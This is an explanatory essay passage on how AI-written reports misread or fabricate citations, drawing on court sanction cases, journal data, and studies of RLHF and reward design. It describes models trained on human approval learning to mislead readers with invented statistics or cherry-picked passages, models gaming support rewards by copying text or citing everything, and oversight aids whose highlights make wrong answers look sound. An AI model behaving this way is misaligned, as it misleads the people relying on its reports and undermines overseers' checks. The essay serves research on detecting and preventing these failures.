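By this definition, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. When the models were asked only to summarize the abstracts, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Peters and Chin-Yee note that one abstract reported that a vein procedure was safe and that doctors could perform it successfully in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure a safe and effective treatment.

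The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 clinical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. Claude models were an exception in the tests on abstracts, where their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

These figures include changes that many readers would consider harmless, such as turning "was associated with" into "is associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their standard and did not assess whether the broader claim was true. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

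Most models did worse when asked for accuracy. When the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. SmoothScore's instructions worked better, possibly because they named specific faults to avoid, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that training contributes to the overgeneralization. People who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach the model to leave out hedges. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate one-sentence research findings. Laypeople considered unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular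 events" more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. Models may also overgeneralize in summaries because they associate unqualified wording with stronger evidence, but the study cannot show this because it measured only ratings.

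## Whether misreadings really escape more often: courts, classrooms and journals

Lawyers and judges have strong reasons to catch bad citations. A lawyer who finds one in an opponent's brief can use it to win, and a judge can fine whoever filed it. Few people who receive an AI-written report have as much reason to open its sources, so court records are a useful test of whether misreadings escape detection more often than fabrications.

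### What the court database records

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on false material from an AI system. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 1,522 by the end of the month. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed. Other trackers use different rules. For example, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

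Charlotin labels each problem as a fabrication, a false quotation or a misrepresentation. These labels roughly match fabricated sources, fabricated quotations and misreadings, although they also cover things like invented exhibits. The table counts the 50 entries that were newest at the end of May, which are for decisions dated 19 to 29 May.

| Problems listed | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fabrication only | 12 |
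| Fabrication and misrepresentation | 21 |
| Fabrication and false quotation | 4 |
| All three | 5 |
| False quotation only | 4 |
| False quotation and misrepresentation | 1 |
| Misrepresentation only | 1 |
| None | 2 |

Charlotin lists fabrications in 42 of the decisions, misrepresentations in 28 and false quotations in 14. But 26 of the 28 decisions with a misrepresentation also have a fabrication.

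One possible reason is that an invented case draws attention to a filing. A judge who finds one has good reason to read the other cited cases and may then discover that some do not support the brief. When every cited case is real, the judge has no such warning.

The pattern has other possible causes. A person who files invented cases without checking them probably hasn't checked the real ones either, so the two errors would often occur together even if they were equally easy to catch. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before AI, so a judge who finds that a real case doesn't support an argument may reject the argument without mentioning AI, and the decision would never enter the database. People representing themselves account for 30 of the 50 entries, so the mix of errors may differ from that in reports by professionals.

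### Why detected errors cannot settle the question

If people file *N* errors of some kind and readers catch a share *c* of them, the record will show *N* × *c* errors. The 50 entries list 74 fabricated items and 35 misrepresented ones, but very different combinations of *N* and *c* would produce those totals.

| Catch rate, fabrications | Catch rate, misreadings | Fabrications filed | Misreadings filed |
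|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 148 | 70 |
| 80% | 40% | 93 | 88 |
| 80% | 10% | 93 | 350 |

In the top row, fabrications are twice as common as misreadings and no easier to catch. In the bottom row, misreadings are almost four times as common as fabrications, and 315 of the 350 go unnoticed. Both rows fit the database equally well. To choose between them, somebody would have to read every case cited in a set of filings, including filings that nobody had complained about.

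### When somebody reads every cited case

In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), the defendants' lawyer reviewed all 24 cases cited in a motion and questioned 18 of them. She believed two did not exist. The defendants said twelve others did not support the points they were cited for, and the remaining four did not contain the words quoted from them. On this account, an existence check would have caught two of the 18.

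These allegations come from the opposing lawyer, who had a strong incentive to read the citations harshly. The motion was already under suspicion, so its mix of errors may not be typical.

A court made similar findings itself in *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal about a defamation-related claim. Lagesen (2026) found that the opening brief cited six of its nine cases for quotations that don't exist or for rules that nobody could plausibly attribute to those cases. All six cases are real, so they would have passed an existence check.

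The court's chart of the problems also shows, unusually, what an opponent missed or left alone. The opposing brief objected to the use of three of the cases. The chart records no response from it on *Tubra v. Cooke*, from which the opening brief had taken an invented quotation, or on *Handy v. Lane County*, which the opening brief said emphasized government transparency, an emphasis the court could not find. The opposing lawyer may have noticed both errors and decided not to spend space on them. If she didn't notice them, the same motivated reader missed both a fabricated quotation and a misreading.

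The opposing side billed about 23 hours for its answering brief and its replies on the errors, and the court ordered the lawyers who made the errors to pay the $8,044.25. Any answering brief would have taken much of that time, but the opposing side explained that it spent some of it looking for quotations that did not exist, rereading cases for rules they did not contain, and doing more research to confirm its understanding of the law. Without a script to search the text, disproving a fabricated quotation can take as much reading as disproving a misreading.

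Filings that cite only real cases may become more common as lawyers move from general chatbots to legal research tools. *Hallucination-Free?* tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real documents before answering. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Those figures are only an upper limit on how often the tools cited a source that did not support the answer, because they also include wrong answers. The tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since.

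The problem persists, however. Lagesen points to *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision. A lawyer in that case used CoCounsel, an AI program sold with the legal database Westlaw. His briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

### Corrections that left the false law in place

Two court cases show what can happen when a writer fixes only the errors that are easy to see.

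On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day.

Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* as support for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such idea.

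Deleting the quotation marks around a fabricated quotation turns it into a misreading. Without them, a script can't check the claim by searching the court opinion for the exact words, so someone has to read the opinion.

The defendants did read it, and sent the judge a letter listing the misrepresentations that remained. By then, though, they knew that the lawyer had not checked the AI tool's output. According to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), the court fined the lawyer in November and did not penalize his firm. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

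*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* grew out of a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs filed three briefs over five months containing 15 citations to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the defendants asked for sanctions, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer filed amended versions. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, which draws on the court's orders, explains that he cut the invented cases and quotations but kept the legal claims they were meant to support, without citations. In one instance, he removed only the quotation marks and kept the words.

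Judge Mark Clarke wrote that the amended briefs "continue to contain misstatements of law", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. He called the changes an attempted cover-up and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

Most of the statements left behind in *Couvrette* cited nothing, so they were no longer misreadings and were even harder for a citation checker to catch. A program that splits a document into claim-citation pairs skips any sentence without a citation. Removing the invented cases could therefore have raised the brief's score while leaving its account of the law just as wrong.

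In *Williams v. Honl* too, the lawyer offered an amended brief that dropped an invented quotation but still cited the same case, *Staten v. Steel*, for a broad distinction between public and private matters. The court called the amended brief problematic in its own right and refused to accept it.

These cases show how false statements can outlast a correction, but not how often. They are on record because somebody noticed that the correction had failed. If a lawyer removes the invented cases and nobody rereads the rest, no court decision will record any misreadings that remain. Corrected briefs can also contain fabrications. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

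### Classrooms and journals

There is much less evidence from teaching. The engineering teacher at the University of Sydney found that nonexistent papers were quick to spot, while invented quotations attributed to real papers were slow to disprove. This matches the difference in effort that the lawyers describe, but it is one marker's experience, with no count of either error. The teacher also can't know how many bad citations earned full marks because nobody suspected them.

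Misreadings have been counted better in medical journals, and most of that data predates AI writing. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of claims are seriously misrepresented, while Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of biomedical references are invented. Taken at face value, these figures make serious misreadings in print about 30 times as common as invented references.

The comparison is rough. The misreadings come from articles published over almost four decades, while the invented references come from a single recent period. The units also differ, because one reference can support several claims. Even so, these differences alone seem unlikely to reverse a 30-fold gap.

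But finding more misreadings in print does not mean that each one is more likely to escape. Journals might receive 30 times as many misreadings as invented references and catch the same share of each. To calculate an escape rate, researchers need to know how many errors were in the manuscripts before review. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions and found that 85.3% of invented references survived. Baethge and Jergas had no count of misreadings before review.

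The 85.3% figure limits how much more often misreadings could escape than inventions. Even if every misreading in those preprints had reached print, misreadings would have escaped only about 1.17 times as often (1 / 0.853). So journals now catch few errors of either kind. Misreadings could still do far more damage in total, because there are so many more of them.

### Three objections

Critics of the claim that misreadings are harder to oversee can start from that result. Even a quick check catches fabrications only if someone runs it. The lawyers in *Couvrette* could have looked up the 15 nonexistent cases in a few minutes, but the court found that they hadn't tried. Judges can also fail to check. Charlotin's entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal, lists both a lawyer and a judge as apparent users of AI and records a fabricated case. The appeal court reversed the judgment.

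This objection is right about current practice, but the problem it describes is cheap to fix. A journal or court could start looking up every citation automatically next month, and that would stop most fabricated ones. The same money would pay for very little reading of sources to catch misreadings. The gap between how often misreadings and fabrications escape would therefore widen as institutions adopted automatic lookup.

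Critics can also argue that fabrications are sometimes harder to prove than misreadings. A reader can settle a dispute about *Perconti* by reading it. But when a search for a workshop paper or a small institute's report fails, the source may be invented, or it may be real and published somewhere no index covers. A determined author or a model can also forge the missing document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI-invented citations famous, the lawyers at first stood by the fake cases and gave the court what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

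This difficulty is probably greater outside the courts. A judicial opinion normally has a named court, a date and a docket number, so people can check it against official records. In *Mata*, the judge made the lawyers write to each judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Much of what AI-written reports cite, such as company web pages and unpublished manuscripts, has no comparable records. An overseer may have to treat citations to those sources as unverified without ever showing that they are fake. This still protects the reader, but it takes longer and penalizes some honest writers.

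The remaining objection is that many misreadings are small, and a reader who misses one may lose very little. In the figures from Baethge and Jergas, slightly more than half of the errors were not serious. If reviewers tend to notice large errors and overlook trivial ones, a high escape rate for misreadings would be less serious than it sounds. Opponents in court sometimes catch serious misreadings quickly, as the defendants in *Leiske* did in five days. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff reported that a federal prosecutor's filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated what real cases had decided, and the court agreed after its own review.

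Even without the minor errors, 8.0% of the claims were seriously wrong, and all of those had passed peer review. How quickly the errors were caught in court is weak evidence about misreadings alone, because both briefs also contained fabricated quotations that could have raised suspicion first.

### Who takes the blame

A fabricated citation also proves that the person who signed the report did not check the claim against the cited paper, because the paper does not exist. They may have looked it up carelessly or asked a chatbot to confirm it. A misreading is compatible with careful work, because that person may have read the source and understood it differently.

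If a reviewer challenges the sentence "The tablet works in adults of all ages" as a misreading of the invented sleep trial, its author can reply that the trial included people over 65, that the average effect was positive, and that the older group was too small to support a separate conclusion. The reply may be wrong, but answering it takes knowledge of statistics and another round of letters. An author who cited the nonexistent paper on relapse has no such defense.

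The lawyer in *Leiske* tried a defense of this kind. After the defendants complained about the corrected brief, he insisted that its authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", as Will records. The first claim is easy to check, but to reject the second, the judge had to explain what *Perconti* is about. The lawyer also objected that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and Will answered that false citations leave nothing to negotiate.

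Courts can still punish misreadings. A notice by the Oregon Court of Appeals, *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority*, defines fabricated authority broadly enough to include a real citation attached to a rule that is "not reasonably related" to it. According to Vaquill AI, the court's sanctions are $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation or a false statement of law. In *Farris*, the appeals court wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer.

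The wording of these rules leaves room for argument, however. Lagesen condemned readings that were "not plausible", and the notice covers rules that are not "reasonably" related to the case. A lawyer who cites a case for slightly more than it decided can usually call the reading plausible, and pressing a favorable interpretation is part of the job. Scientists have similar freedom in discussing what a result means.

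Penalties also tend to depend on what people can count. The federal judge in *Couvrette* used Oregon's rates to set a fine of $15,500, with $7,500 for the 15 nonexistent cases and $8,000 for the eight fabricated quotations. The false statements of law that remained in the amended briefs did not increase the fine, although they contributed to the harsher decision to dismiss the claims.

This gives writers a reason to remove fabrications first. A lawyer or scientist who fears a fine or a ban can run a reference checker, delete whatever it flags and feel safe. The misreadings stay, and the document now looks checked. The Oregon court anticipated this in *Williams*. If the same lawyer files the replacement brief, she must certify that she has read every case it cites and verified that each one exists.

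### Testing both errors on the same readers

The clearest test would be to plant invented sources and misreadings in the same reports, give the reports to the same checkers and compare how often they catch each kind of error. None of the studies described so far does this. The DeepFact experiment came closest, but its published results do not separate the errors by type.

Such an experiment would need to control several factors that the court records don't separate. Both kinds of error would have to affect equally important claims, so that checkers didn't find one kind more often just because it stood out. Some reports would contain only misreadings, to show whether checkers still find them when no invented source has made them suspicious. Checkers would work with their usual tools and a realistic time limit. The reports would also need plenty of sound citations, so that researchers could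 measure how often checkers wrongly flag them.

It would not have to be very large. Suppose checkers catch 90 of 100 invented sources and 60 of 100 misreadings. If each error counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the 30-point difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or just under six points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With 20 errors of each kind, the standard error would be about 13 points and the result much less secure. The expensive part would be preparing the misreadings, because experts would have to read each source and agree that the planted claim really goes beyond it.

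## What happens when a checker's approval is used to train the model

Developers use checks to train models as well as to inspect finished reports. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. An automated score can replace the human ratings. For example, it can be based on whether the final answer matches a known solution, or on the share of sentences a verifier accepts.

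Missed errors do more harm in training than in inspection. An error that an overseer misses when inspecting a report affects only that report, but an error missed during training earns the same reward as a correct sentence, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

### A calculation with uneven catch rates

Suppose a model is writing about the sleep tablet and has no good source for a claim. Adding the claim with a bad citation makes the report look more complete, which raises its score by 1 point. If the checker catches the bad citation, it subtracts 1.5 points. It catches 95% of invented sources and 50% of misreadings. With a benefit *b*, a penalty *L* and a catch rate *c*, the average change in the score is *b* − *cL*.

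| What the model does | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the claim out | 0 |
| Cites an invented source | 1 − 0.95 × 1.5 = −0.425 |
| Misreads a real source | 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25 |

Training a model on the checker's approval would make fabrications rarer and misreadings more common. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because the model only has to make both errors occasionally for training to discourage one and reinforce the other.

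The result depends on the size of the penalty for a flagged citation. Training rewards misreadings but not fabrications only if the penalty is between about 1.05 and 2 times the benefit of a citation. With a benefit of 1 point and a penalty of 3, fabrications would lose an average of 1.85 points and misreadings 0.5. But a harsher penalty also lowers the score for sound citations that the checker wrongly flags. If it flags 40% of all sound citations, each would lose an average of 0.2 points (1 − 0.4 × 3), and the model would score best by citing nothing.

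The calculation also assumes the model can't write an accurate sentence instead. If false alarms are rare, an accurate sentence earns almost the full point, so a model that can find and understand a good source gains nothing by misreading it. The incentive to misread is strongest when the evidence is missing, hard to follow or too weak to support the conclusion that would score well.

Finally, the calculation assumes a fixed catch rate, which training could easily lower. Suppose half of the misreadings contradict their source, and the checker catches 80% of those. The other half apply a real finding more broadly than the source does, and the checker catches 20% of those, so the overall rate is still 50%. With a penalty of 1.5 points, a contradiction loses an average of 0.2 points and an overbroad claim gains 0.7. As training removes the contradictions, the catch rate for the remaining misreadings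 falls toward 20%, even though the checker has not changed. Such a gap between the two catch rates is plausible, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested missed most of the edits that broadened the population in a claim.

### What people reward when they compare answers

People who rate answers may not reliably penalize invented sources, and they can be almost indifferent to whether a real source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects users' preferences between answers from AI search systems, reports that users favored answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), but favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27). Some of the "irrelevant" citations accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on users' choices.

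*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. They also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a reference. Readers can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so their ratings may penalize some invented references but not misreadings.

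Ordinary training may even make models invent more citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared 12 versions of open models, from base models trained only to predict text to the finished releases. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine from memory. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the finished ones.

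Human approval cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the rise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they were trained on preferences or automated rewards. Base models also rarely cited anything, which kept their rate low. The labels are imperfect too. Naboulsi checked by hand and found that only about 80% of the citations the judging model labeled as invented really were.

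A poorly designed reward could easily make the problem worse. Naboulsi built a preference model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and their format, and never checked whether the cited works existed. It preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so almost all of the preference came from the number of citations.

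A developer could correct this by adding an existence check to the reward. Naboulsi's results can't show what would then happen to misreadings, because the judging model never used its label for real works cited for claims they do not support.

### Readers with the passage and three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. A small Llama model had to choose between two possible answers to each question about a long passage, then argue for its choice. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from general preferences between chatbot answers.

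The researchers then asked 35 people with experience in careful reading to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the whole passage, typically several thousand words, but only three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| Measure | Reward from judgments of arguments | Reward from general preferences |
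|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% |

The model's answers were barely more accurate after training. Readers used the full three minutes both times, so they don't seem to have become less careful.

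The trained model sometimes misled readers by picking out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favor the wrong answer, and at other times by making up evidence. In an argument about open-access publishing, it invented statistics, and the reader agreed because they appeared to support the answer. The untrained model also invented evidence, but readers found it less convincing. The study shows that inventions can survive training when the checker does not reliably penalize them, but it does not separate the two kinds of error, so it cannot show that training favored misreadings.

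In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

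They then repeated the experiment that used general preferences, but with a newer Llama model and some smaller changes, and they gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text made a large difference. They did not repeat the study with human readers or test the other reward, so their results don't show how often readers would have approved the remaining wrong answers.

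Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were deliberate, because people checking a model's work also have limited information. This is true of many readers, who rarely open cited sources. But a developer who can give the checker the full source doesn't need to impose those limits. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on whether its answers were correct, and it misled readers far less often when it was wrong.

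### Mistakes and knowing misstatements

A model can learn to produce misreadings without knowing that they are false. Suppose a research agent writes "works in adults of all ages" and omits the result for people over 65. This is an honest error if the agent never received the result, but a knowing misstatement if it understood the result and left it out. A log of the text the agent received can show that the result was missing. If the result is in the log, the agent may still have overlooked it.

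Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model to separate invented citations from real ones. Given one of each, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. Naboulsi warns that this result does not show that the model knows a citation is fake.

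Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with detection. The method they tried had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned from an ordinary-looking reward. Neither study tested the method on misread sources.

### Training research agents to cite

Many search agents are trained on whether their final answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether this training also improves the agents' citations. They compared three such agents with the model all three started from.

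1. Each model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether the citation had moved to the altered passage.

The passage originally cited was still available, so a model that chose citations by their meaning would be unlikely to switch. In one case, the starting model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon.

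The starting model switched for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The trained agents switched at similar rates, though one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. But it tested whether a model relies on matching words, which is only part of judging support, and the agents could not search as they had in training.

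Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added citations to the reward. They trained agents on questions that contain several clues, such as a description of an unnamed person who founded an unnamed company. A judging model splits each question into separate facts and counts those that meet three conditions:

- The answer names the people, places or things that the fact refers to.
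- The cited pages support the fact.
- The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The agent earns this extra reward only if its final answer is correct. Questions in part of BrowseComp, a difficult web-search benchmark, contained 10.1 facts on average.

| Training of the larger agent | Pages cited | Facts that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples only | 3.8 | 6.2 |
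| Plus a reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Plus a reward for correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The citation reward improved support, while rewarding only correct answers reduced it. Some of the gain may come from collecting more pages rather than reading each one better. The reward also covers only facts that are already in the question, so an agent could overstate something else in its answer without losing points.

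Zhang and colleagues had to block several ways of gaming the score. They counted no more than 20 cited pages, so that an agent could not raise its score by citing everything it found. When they removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, a smaller agent learned to match isolated facts with unrelated people or things, and its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

The judging model agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The claims came from an agent that had not yet been trained on the reward. The judge may have been less accurate once training had favored whatever it accepted.

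Longer reports need broader rewards. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a research agent with separate rewards for citations, format and searching, along with criteria that a model writes for each question. Throughout training, that model compares the agent's answers and adds criteria, including penalties for tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this training. Even so, Singha Roy and colleagues found material smoothing in most of the agent's main conclusions. Without a smoothing score from before the training, nobody can tell whether the rewards reduced or increased it.

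The weight given to citations also matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward that gives 50% of the weight to criteria for the report's content, 20% to citation quality, 20% to format and 10% to searching. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.1 in the content score offsets a fall of 0.25 in citation quality, because each changes the total by 0.05. An agent could therefore score better by covering more points with weaker support.

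### When a support check rewards copying

A reward based only on whether sentences are supported can fail too. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to raise the share of sentences that a verifier judged to be supported. A model can easily raise that share by copying from its sources. In answers to one set of questions, the sentences that a Qwen model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

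The table shows what happened to that model. The KL penalty discourages large changes from the model's original behavior, and the copying penalty lowers the score for copied text.

| Training | Sentences judged supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
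| Support reward and KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

When the model was trained with the support reward alone, its support score became almost perfect, but its answers became much less useful. With the KL penalty, the amount of copying stayed near its original level, but the model declined more questions. With the copying penalty, it declined most questions.

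A copied sentence that keeps its meaning is not a misreading, but a verifier that checks only for support would also accept words copied out of context, such as "Participants slept longer" from the sleep trial.

### Better rewards and better readers

Pham and colleagues also found good evidence that training can reduce unsupported claims. They designed a reward that credits a sentence only if the model wrote it, the sources support it, and it adds something that was not in the question. Their method also scores each sentence separately, so an unsupported sentence gains nothing from being in an otherwise good answer.

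They tested this reward on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of self-written sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The models that judged the sentences were not used in training, so the improvement did not come only from satisfying the original verifier. Human reviewers also found an improvement in one Llama model, whose unsupported share fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The trained models also became less likely to decline questions that the sources did not answer.

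Even the simpler support reward, with the KL penalty, lowered the average share of unsupported self-written sentences for all four models. In the earlier calculation, misreadings stop raising the model's expected reward once the checker catches more than two-thirds of them (1 / 1.5). A good enough support check can therefore reverse the incentive, although any type of misreading that it catches less often may still raise the expected reward.

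More capable models may also make fewer of these errors to begin with. Before training, the four models differed widely.

| Model | Average share of self-written sentences that were unsupported |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 4.7% |

The larger model did better in each family, and the newer Qwen models did much better than the Llama models, even at half the size. A model that reads well can earn the reward with accurate sentences and has less to gain from misreadings.

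These models worked from a few passages that the researchers had selected, which is much easier than writing a report from dozens of web pages. When Onweller and colleagues let stronger models search more, the share of supported facts fell. Pham and colleagues also counted all unsupported sentences together, so their results do not show whether dropped qualifiers and widened claims declined as much as plain errors.

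## Using AI to help an overseer check sources that nobody can read in full

A good check of whether sources support the claims that cite them can make misreadings rarer, but it requires reading the sources. An overseer with 200 citations and one afternoon could hand most of that reading to another AI system. The overseer then depends on a model's account of documents that no person has read.

This is a small case of scalable oversight. In larger cases, often nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a method works. Misreadings are easier to study because the right answer is in the source. Researchers can have one group read a whole document, withhold it from a second group, and measure how much a particular kind of help improves the second group's judgments.

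Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, calculate how much of the gap between the groups the help closes:

(*h* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*),

where *b* is the overseer's accuracy without help, *h* is the accuracy with help, and *r* is the accuracy of a judge who has the full text.

### Pointers to the exact passage

The simplest way AI can help is by pointing the overseer to the sentences that bear on a claim. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a model pick the most useful sentence for checking a claim, then the sentence that added most to the first, and so on. Readers saw the sentences in that order and stopped when they had enough to judge the claim. To compare this program with one that showed a fixed set of sentences, the researchers had five computer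 science students use both to judge 100 claims.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Sentences read per claim | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Five readers are too few to establish the size of the benefit, and the conditions were easier than in a real report. The model had an average of 13 to 42 sentences to choose from per claim, depending on the dataset, while a scientific paper has hundreds. The model also did much worse when a reader needed three or more sentences to reach a verdict.

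An overseer who stops reading early can miss a qualifier elsewhere in the source. If the AI points to "Participants slept longer" in the sleep trial, that sentence seems to settle whether the tablet works, so the overseer stops before reaching the result for people over 65. The overseer still has to trust that nothing outside the selected sentences changes their meaning. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news headlines and their images, found that missing background was the main reason previews with no false statements misled readers.

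Pointers can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each answer to arithmetic and reading questions. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
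|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. Even then, readers accept more wrong answers. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, readers would accept an average of 4.5 of them with highlights and 2.8 without. The highlights linked an answer to its question, not to an outside source, so their effect on checking citations could be larger or smaller.

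### A critic that looks for qualifications

A critic is a model that searches for flaws in another model's work. An overseer can tell it to check each cited source for conditions, exceptions and conflicting results, and to quote them exactly. Suppose the work cites a study for the claim "The tablet works in adults of all ages", but the study found no effect in people over 65. A good critic would quote the sentence that reports this result.

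The overseer needs very little trust in the critic when it reports a problem, because a script can confirm that the quoted words are in the paper and the overseer can read the sentences around them. Relying on a report of no problems takes much more trust, because the critic may have skipped a table or missed why a result mattered.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in earlier experiments, model-written critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Their own experiment used programming and logic puzzles, where software can check the answers. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution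 and there was no critic.

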